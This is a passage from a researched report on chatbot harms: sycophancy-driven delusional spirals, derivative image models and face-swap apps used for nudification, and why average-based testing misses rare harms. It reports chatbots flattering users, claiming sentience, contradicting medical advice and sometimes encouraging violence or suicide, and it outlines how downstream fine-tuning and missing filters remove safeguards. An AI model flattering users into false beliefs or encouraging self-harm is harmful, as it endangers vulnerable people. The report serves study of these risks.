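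The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, about half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became that sure significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random did less damage, so the chatbot's agreement with users mattered as well as its falsehoods.

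Limiting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem. A fact picked at random has a 40% chance of supporting a user who says that vaccines are dangerous. A sycophantic chatbot with two facts to choose from can give her true evidence for this false belief 64% of the time.

Warning the user also helped. In another version of the model, she knew that the chatbot might flatter her but had to work out how often. She soon noticed very heavy flattery and discounted it. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than she did with an impartial chatbot. Selective truths fooled her more often than invented claims did, probably because they left fewer signs of flattery. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral.

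The model shows that a selectively agreeable source can be enough to produce false certainty. It does not show how a delusion in the psychiatric sense forms, because the modeled user would change her mind if she received better evidence. The model also gives her no other source of evidence, such as a relative, doctor or newspaper.

Experiments on real people have found a milder effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on conflicts between people, with 1,604 participants. Sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. This is good evidence for two steps of the mechanism, growing conviction and growing distance from people who disagree, but these effects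 are much less severe than psychosis.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

The most detailed record of real cases comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University. The researchers collected the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot or whose relatives had reported it. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, although the researchers could not identify the model that nine of the participants had used.

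The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing romantic interest. They then used a Gemini model to check every message against the codes. In a test on 560 items, Gemini matched the majority human judgment 77.9% of the time. It did much worse on some codes, so the researchers recommend using it only for broad statistics or initial screening.

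More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. The sycophancy figure is broad because it includes messages that summarise the user's words to show understanding, which therapists also do and which is not always flattery.

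About half of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into new conversations and kept improving it. In doing so, the user supplied the memory that carried the belief from one conversation to the next. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

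Two researchers manually checked every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. The table shows how the chatbots responded to the confirmed messages. A response could fall into more than one row.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
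| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper is inconsistent in places. One passage gives a figure of 17% for encouragement of violence, but the chart and the published summary give 33.3%. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. He appears to be the same user who later died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

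### What the logs cannot show without a comparison group

The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 users showed delusions because of how they were selected. The study also had no comparison group. If contented users of the same chatbots also received flattery in 70% of replies, sycophancy alone could not explain these 19 people's delusions. If contented users received much less, the case against the chatbots would be stronger but still not conclusive, because someone who announces a cosmic discovery gives a sycophantic chatbot more to praise.

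The findings on attachment have a similar problem. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have both expressed romantic interest and talked longer.

The logs contain no diagnoses or later medical outcomes. They cannot show who was ill before the first message, or how common such spirals are among chatbot users generally.

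Morrin and colleagues examined 17 cases reported in the press for *Delusions by design?*, a paper they posted before peer review. Chatbots often reflected users' beliefs back with little disagreement, which Morrin described to Scientific American as "a sort of echo chamber for one". The later version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* concludes that chatbots might validate or amplify delusions, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. Press cases may make psychosis in previously healthy people look more common than it is, because journalists look for surprising stories, and a healthy accountant who loses touch with reality is more surprising than a patient with schizophrenia whose delusions get worse.

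### What patient records add

Hospital records have the opposite bias, because they include only people who reached psychiatric care. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 181 relevant notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, 11 of whom had worsened delusions. Others had problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

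Aarhus University's *New research* stresses that the study does not show a direct causal link. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led it, thinks the records capture only "the tip of the iceberg", because they include chatbot use only when staff learned of it and wrote it down. He attributes part of the rise in such notes to growing awareness among staff. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

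A larger US search looked more closely at the chatbot's role. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, who had a psychotic disorder and whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their symptoms. They compare this with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures cover different populations and neither measures how many illnesses chatbots caused.

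The researchers sorted the 28 patients by the role the chatbot seemed to have played. In 18, it had amplified existing symptoms. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusion, and three had been healthy before the chatbot set off their symptoms. The remaining patient fitted none of these categories.

For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode. First episodes were much less common among psychotic patients who used AI harmlessly, for instance to find recipes (3 of 17), and among those whose delusions involved AI but whose notes did not record chatbot use (8 of 28). A first episode does not mean that the chatbot started the illness. The researchers put only three patients in the category for new symptoms in healthy people, so they must have judged that the chatbot played some other role in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes. Most of the 28 also had some earlier psychiatric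 treatment.

### Young adults at risk of psychosis

Surveys can reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and analysed 952 responses. They used a standard questionnaire that asks about early symptoms of psychosis, such as odd beliefs and unusual perceptions, and how distressing they are. Of the 846 people who had used generative AI, 241 scored high enough to count as at elevated risk, which is a reason for a proper assessment but not a diagnosis.

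People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried AI, but they used it differently.

| Answer | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| AI can reveal that I am special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI has shown me how others try to control my actions | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |

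The last three rows are consistent with chatbots feeding paranoid and grandiose ideas. However, a person who already feels persecuted is likely to agree with statements about persecution, whether those statements mention AI, neighbours or the police. Everyone answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. Buck and Maheux draw no conclusion about whether chatbots did these people more harm than good.

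### Weighing the three explanations

The dispute over cause is about what would have happened without the chatbot. If chatbots only supply the content of a delusion, the person would have fallen ill at about the same time and just as badly, but with delusions about something else. If chatbots amplify illness, the person would have been less ill. If they cause it, the person would have stayed well. The last two explanations can overlap, because someone with a hidden vulnerability might have stayed well for life without a trigger.

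History gives some support to the idea that chatbots only supply the content of delusions. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. The machine did not exist, so it could not have made them ill. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use may be a modern equivalent. This explanation is less convincing when the chatbot takes part in the delusion. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They did not consider the chatbot the main cause of his illness, but a chatbot that argues against treatment can make an illness harder to manage.

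Amplification has the broadest support. It was the most common role in the Vanderbilt records, and the logs, the mathematical model and the experiments on sycophancy suggest how it could happen. Bergson and colleagues also cite simulations in which GPT-4o responded particularly badly to delusional users in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge them. But the evidence from patients depends on clinicians' judgement. Someone whose psychosis is getting worse for other reasons may spend more time with a chatbot and tell it stranger things, and the clinical notes could look much the same as if the chatbot had amplified the delusions.

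The evidence is weakest for the claim that chatbots make healthy people ill. Three Vanderbilt patients and some well-publicised cases, including Torres, appear to fit this claim, but other possible causes are often present. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was taking a prescribed stimulant and had slept very little. She recovered with treatment, but her psychosis returned after she stopped her antipsychotic medicine, restarted the stimulant and continued her heavy chatbot use, any of which could have caused the relapse.

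*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case with the same difficulty. A 13-year-old girl's chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers, and the chat log went back three months. But when she reached hospital, she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion and had not slept for a week, any of which would make a doctor look for a physical illness.

Age also makes it more likely that chatbot use and psychosis will coincide by chance. Schizophrenia and related disorders usually appear in the late teens to mid-twenties, after a period of milder symptoms, and people of that age are also among the keenest users of AI. Some of these users would have developed psychosis anyway, and some of those will have been talking to a chatbot when it began.

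### Studies that could separate them

A study would need to follow people starting before they become ill. Researchers could recruit chatbot users at different levels of risk, measure their symptoms every week and, with their consent, collect their chat logs. If flattering replies came before a rise in symptoms, even among people who had been equally unwell the week before, that would support amplification. If symptoms rose first and heavy use followed, the illness would more likely be causing the heavy use. Testing whether chatbots can make healthy people psychotic would take far more participants, because few low-risk people develop psychosis in any given year.

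Researchers could use national health registers to test the claim that chatbots only supply the content of delusions. If so, more patients would mention AI, but the total number of first episodes of psychosis would not rise. A rise would count against the claim if researchers could rule out other causes, such as changes in drug use or diagnosis.

A randomised trial could test amplification more directly. Researchers could recruit vulnerable people who already use a chatbot and randomly assign half of them a version that gently questions unlikely beliefs and encourages contact with family or a doctor. The others would keep the ordinary version, since it would be unethical to give them one designed to flatter them. If delusions became weaker or less distressing in the first group than in the second, the chatbot's manner would have affected them. If only the subject of the delusions changed,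 the content explanation would be much better supported.

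## Why does harm often arise in products built on a model rather than in the model as tested?

A test of a chatbot shows how one model behaves with one set of instructions. The same model could also run, without retraining, inside a homework helper, a horoscope app or a virtual girlfriend. The companies that sell those products choose the instructions, the audience and the filters, so the developer's test results may be a poor guide to how those products behave.

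### From the base model to the user

In a hypothetical example, a company trains an image model and leaves most nude pictures out of the training data. Its testers ask for nude pictures of famous women, and the model either draws them badly or triggers a filter. The company is satisfied and publishes the weights.

A hobbyist then trains the model further on pornography, which restores what the company left out. A hosting site offers the new version for download, with tags that make it easy to find. An app maker builds it into a photo editor, leaves out the filter and adds a hidden prompt, so users only have to press a button. An app store lists the editor as entertainment, and the audience grows from people who can run a model at home to anyone with a phone. A payment company collects the subscriptions, which gives the app maker a reason to advertise. A user with a grudge against a classmate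 can now make a pornographic image of them with only a photograph.

The company's own copy would still pass the original test, so somebody would have to test the finished app.

### Derivative models of real people

People also make derivative models that generate images of one particular person. They mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes much less computing power than retraining a whole model.

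A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, keeps these grids fixed during training and trains a pair of thin grids for each large one it adapts. The software then multiplies the pair together and adds the product to the large grid. A 3,000 by 3,000 grid has 9 million numbers, while two thin grids of 3,000 by 16 have 96,000 in total, about 1% as many. The thin grids fit in a small file that anyone with the base model can add to it.

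In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such models on two hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai, they collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022. Of these models, 80% were LoRAs. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One of the 2,804 uploaders had uploaded 975 of the models.

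The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on both sites. They read the names and descriptions and judged that 2,083 variants were meant to depict identifiable people. Of those 2,083, 96% depicted women.

Guides on Civitai recommended 20 to 30 pictures for training a Flux LoRA, and most people with a social media account have posted that many of themselves. One video tutorial promised a finished model in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

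For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models, so they could not count how many produced sexual images. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", though 14.5% had the tag "sexy". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. Download counts are also a rough measure, because one file can produce thousands of pictures or none. The study missed models that people kept private.

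### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, free demonstrations that let people run a model in a web browser without downloading or training anything. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated Spaces for AI Forensics, a European organisation that audits algorithms.

On 25 June 2026, researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for each of 14 tasks. They used a language model to review the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. Most of the few output checks used a ready-made safety function from Stable Diffusion, so adding one would not have required much work. The count could have missed filters outside a Space's own code.

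The researchers therefore also tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and asked, in plain words, for a topless version, which seven of the nine models produced.

To see what people wanted from such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of which were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and women were the targets in 95% of those cases. Of all the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor.

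Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, whereas the most popular models on Civitai depicted actresses and musicians. The difference makes sense because editing a photograph of a neighbour doesn't require training a new model. But the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but that may be too confident. A free, anonymous tool could attract people whom other image editors have refused, and someone who received an error message might have reworded the request and been counted twice. The experiment is good evidence that strangers will quickly try to misuse an ordinary-looking editor, but it can't show what share of all image editing is abusive.

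### Face-swap apps sold as harmless fun

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, found 420 apps by searching for "face swap" in Apple's and Google's app stores. They tested the 155 that worked and let users combine two pictures of their own. In each app, a researcher tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures that showed men and women with light and dark skin.

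| Result | Apple | Google | Both stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some swaps | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four swaps | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

None of the apps advertised nudification in its store description. Many suggested swapping faces with celebrities, friends or family. Of the 106 with terms of service, 38 required the consent of the people in the pictures, but these apps were no more likely to have a working filter. Popular apps weren't measurably safer either. An app store that reviewed only descriptions and terms of service would therefore have had little chance of telling the safe apps from the unsafe ones.

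Some of the filters had been poorly tested. Of the 16 apps that blocked some swaps but not others, eight failed only on a picture of a person with dark skin. One was the Android version of Reface, which has more than 100 million installs.

A test of the face-swap model alone would count a natural-looking result as a success, and the nudity comes from material the user supplies. The app maker is better placed to stop the misuse. Most of the apps whose privacy policies described how they handled faces sent the pictures to the company's servers, where a filter could check them.

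The study probably missed some apps, because it used one search term and excluded video. Some apps may also treat AI-generated pictures differently from real photographs.

### What the original developer can still do

A developer's power to respond depends on how it released the model.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do later | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A model people can download | Improve the next version | Recall copies, watch how people use them or restore a filter |
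| A model other companies reach through an API | Filter requests, update the model or cut off a customer | Reliably know how an app presents the model or who uses it |
| A platform where users write the characters | Delete characters, filter chats, set age limits and update the model | Test every character before users write it |

Cutting off an API customer works only if the model developer notices the misuse, and the customer may be able to open another account or switch to an open model. A platform that runs its own model has more control. Character.AI could end open-ended chat for all its under-18 accounts because the characters, the model and the accounts were on its own service. Although Character.AI could not have tested millions of future characters individually, it could have tested the kinds that users were likely to write.

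### Who has to test under EU law

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to those who provide a model, those who modify it and those who build or use a product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission distinguishes between these roles, but do not bind courts.

The Commission measures training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

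| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| Modifier who uses more than a third of the original training compute | Take on a provider's duties, mostly limited to the modification |
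| Provider of a system, such as an app | Follow the rules for AI systems, including the ban on nudification tools |
| Deployer, who uses the system | Not use it to make the banned images |

The computing threshold for modifiers is far above what a typical LoRA needs. A graphics card doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a generous figure for a home computer, would do 9 × 10¹⁷ in 15 minutes. For an original model trained with 10²³ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², which is 37,000 times that 15-minute total and would take the card more than a year.

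The European Commission deliberately set a high compute threshold for modifications. According to its *General FAQ*, the threshold lets most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet it. Compute is a reasonable guide to whether a modification has made a model more capable in general, but a poor guide to whom the model can be used to harm. Training a model on twenty photographs of a colleague adds almost nothing to its general ability, but can let someone use it to harm that colleague.

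Specialised models can fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's examples include a model that can only fill in missing parts of pictures and one that can only turn text into speech, even if each took 10²⁴ operations to train. Nudification and voice cloning rely on these abilities. Open-source providers also don't have to draw up the technical documentation, which includes their test results, unless their model poses systemic risk.

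The nudification ban, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act, fills part of this gap because it applies regardless of compute. It requires providers to have safeguards and to correct misuse that people observe or report, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). A face-swap app without a nudity filter would probably break the ban. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a LoRA file on its own, since the ban covers AI systems and the file does nothing until someone adds it to other software.

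American law reaches fewer of the companies involved. Daffalla and colleagues point out that the Take It Down Act covers platforms where people share images, which probably excludes app stores and face-swap apps that only generate images. A law requiring filters could also face a First Amendment challenge. Minnesota passed the first state ban on nudification apps in April 2026, but only three of the 70 Android apps in the study came from US developers.

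### The argument over open release

Open models let researchers inspect a system and small companies adapt it without a large company's permission. The Commission gives research, innovation and economic growth as reasons for its open-source exemptions. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, warns that the nudification ban could be too broad. It argues that open-source providers should not be liable for other people's misuse if they take appropriate precautions and their systems do not explicitly facilitate fake nudes.

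On this view, the law should focus on the companies that make abuse easy and profitable, such as hosting sites, app stores and payment firms. Developers have limited options because users can often undo a model's safeguards by training it locally, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge.

That limitation also strengthens the case against open release. If no safeguard reliably survives a download, publishing the weights is the last decision the developer fully controls. The Oxford data give some reason to doubt the possible defense that keeping the next model private would achieve little because capable models are already public. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and 29% of the Flux variants examined depicted real people, compared with 7% for Stable Diffusion. Better training tools may explain some of the increase, but the release of a new open model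 seems to have made a difference. During the study, one of the three researchers worked for Google DeepMind, whose own image generators are closed.

### Whether pressure further down the chain has worked

Civitai's record suggests that a host can enforce a rule when it tries. The site prohibited photorealistic depictions of children, reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child sexual abuse material, and removed 5 to 10 models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to depict children photorealistically, but they found thousands designed to depict real adults, for whom the rules were looser. They could not tell whether the blocked models had moved to private groups.

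Payment companies later pushed Civitai to ban all models of real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers counted on Civitai, so the ban may have reduced the public supply. But nobody has published a count of copies people kept or shared privately.

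Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that several prolific uploaders still had active accounts when it was published. The company said it was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and encouraged people to report it.

Automatic checks could reduce this reliance on reports. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the web page accompanying the investigation, describes a prototype from August that tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. The prototype flagged some Spaces that could. In a letter of 30 July published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), a US senator asked Hugging Face what review it did before a tool that could make such images became public.

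The evidence on app stores is also mixed. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to block prohibited material, while Apple has no equivalent rule. This may be why fewer of the Android face-swap apps allowed all four nude swaps, but the two stores may also attract different developers. Even so, 59% is a high failure rate for apps covered by Google's rule. Daffalla and colleagues recommend that both stores regularly run their own tests on a sample of image apps.

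When the EU ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple and Google, among other things, how they stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps, The Brussels Times reported. According to UA.News, 81 members of the European Parliament want investigations of AI providers, platforms, app stores and advertising services that fail to comply.

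## Why can a test that looks good on average miss serious harm to a few?

A developer can test its finished product on thousands of real users and still miss a harm that affects a few people in every million. The trial may not include any of those people. If it does include one, that person's bad experience will barely change the average.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports the percentage of users who show certain signs in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

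| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are signs in conversations, not diagnoses or harms that ChatGPT caused. Someone may have been manic before opening the app, and the chatbot's reply may have helped. The groups also overlap, because one person can show several signs.

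A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentages. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the old rate to calculate that over 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to the chatbot. The same method gives 630,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures assume the rates have not changed, although OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially.

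### How large a trial would need to be

Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot seriously harms one in 100 of the people with signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody has measured the actual share. At that rate, there would be seven cases per million users, or 5,600 among 800 million.

If a harm affects 7 in every million users, a trial of 10,000 users would contain 0.07 cases on average. Each user has a 99.9993% chance of avoiding the harm, so the chance that all 10,000 avoid it is 0.999993^10,000, or about 93%. That leaves about a 7% chance that the trial contains at least one case.

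The same calculation shows how many users a developer would need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If *p* is each user's risk and *n* is the number of users, the chance of seeing no cases has to fall to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is very small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a risk of seven in a million, the developer would need about 430,000 users.

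A developer can also use the rule to interpret a trial with no cases. If nobody among *n* people comes to harm, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A trial of 10,000 people with no cases therefore only rules out risks above three in 10,000. With 800 million users, as many as 240,000 people could still come to harm.

Drug researchers face the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in its trials. In *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, the researchers needed about 3,800 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect with a rate of 0.079%, which is close to OpenAI's rate for signs of psychosis or mania. They planned to recruit 20,000 because they also wanted to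 measure the rate precisely and find out who was most at risk.

A chatbot developer also could not tell from one case whether a new version was worse than the old one. If the old version seriously harmed seven users in a million and the new one harmed 14, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 3.4 million users on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small companion app may not have that many users, but 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 8 million people, would be enough.

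OpenAI could therefore run a large enough trial, but it would also have to recognize the harm. When researchers report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for it, how many people they studied and for how long. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering April 2025 update measured users' ratings and behaviour, which would not reliably reveal a psychotic episode.

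### What an average hides

In another invented example, a new version of a chatbot raises almost everyone's satisfaction from 7.0 to 7.1 out of 10, but for seven users in every million, satisfaction falls from 7.0 to zero. The average still rises by 0.09995 points, which a report would round to 0.1.

That example assumes the harmed users give the chatbot a bad score. But a man who believes that a chatbot has recognised his genius might give it 10 out of 10, so his delusion would make the new version look slightly better.

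Average use can be just as misleading. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Fewer than 2% talked to it for more than three hours straight, but even 1% would be 10,000 of every million teenage users. OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. In more than half, the teenager did neither, and some of those who stopped might have done so without a reminder.

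A high pass rate can also leave many failures across a huge number of conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* put the weekly total at about 18 billion messages, so 0.05% would be 9 million. If 1% of the replies to those messages broke the policies, that would be 90,000 a week. The real number could be quite different, because simulated conversations are not a random sample of real ones. A reply can also break a policy without hurting anyone.

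### Why most alarms would be false

A developer could use software to search conversations for people in trouble instead of relying on averages. Suppose a detector for signs of psychosis or mania flags 99% of the people who show them (99% sensitivity) and ignores 99% of everyone else (99% specificity). The table shows the expected results for a million users if 0.07% of them showed signs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
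|---|---|---|---|
| Shows signs | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Shows no signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,686 | 989,314 | 1,000,000 |

Only 693 of the 10,686 alarms, or about 6.5%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of people without signs, but there are so many of them that the false alarms far outnumber the true ones. At 800 million users, it would raise about 8.5 million alarms a week, about 8 million of them false. For half of the alarms to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 99.93%.

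Finding the people who come to serious harm would be harder still. If one in 100 of those who show signs comes to serious harm, the 10,686 people flagged would include about seven of them.

OpenAI says in a footnote to its estimates that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. Similarly, a very accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

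False alarms also make it hard to measure how common the signs are. Simply counting this detector's alarms would suggest that 1.07% of users showed signs, about 15 times the true figure. Researchers can subtract the expected false alarms, but they need to know the error rate very precisely. If the detector wrongly flagged 1.05% of people without signs and the researchers assumed 1%, they would estimate 0.12% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures, but it did not publish its detector's error rates with them. The 560,000 is therefore best read as a rough indication of scale.

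Human reviewers could check the alarms, but they also make mistakes and disagree with each other. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the company does next. A message to a relative could harm the user much more than a slightly more careful reply would. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, discussed OpenAI's plan to alert a user's trusted contact in a crisis. Its entry, *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026), includes privacy violations and distress from false notifications among the possible harms.

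Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but misses more people who need help. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the US children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports missed cases. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The test shows that alerts can fail, but a dozen or so accounts are too few to show how often they fail in ordinary use.

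### Who is missing from test panels

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry on Rottenberg's laptop. NPR reports that Rottenberg had hidden the depth of her distress from her parents and the friend, and that her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. A study that recruited suicidal patients through their therapists would therefore have missed her.

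Many teenagers would be missing from such a study because they have no therapist. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a US government study in which 18.1% of people aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, of whom 40% had received no mental health treatment. Some young people turn to AI instead. In a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice.

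A large panel may also include too few people from a vulnerable group. If a trial of 10,000 people includes 200 teenagers and no one is harmed, the rule of three gives an upper limit on risk of 1.5% for teenagers, compared with 0.03% for the whole panel. The developer needs to report results for each group separately and recruit more people from the groups it is worried about.

Isolated heavy users are also hard to recruit, because someone who spends every night talking to a chatbot may not want to fill in questionnaires about it. OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial included few such people.

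Researchers also can't ethically recruit everyone they would like to study. A person with severe delusions may be unable to understand what they are agreeing to. If a participant describes a plan for suicide, the researchers have to step in, and the trial then measures the combined effect of the chatbot and professional help. Children generally need a parent's permission, which tends to exclude teenagers who hide their chatbot use. It would be wrong to give suicidal people a version that researchers suspect is more dangerous. Simulating vulnerable users avoids these problems, but researchers can then judge only the chatbot's replies, because a simulated person can't be harmed.

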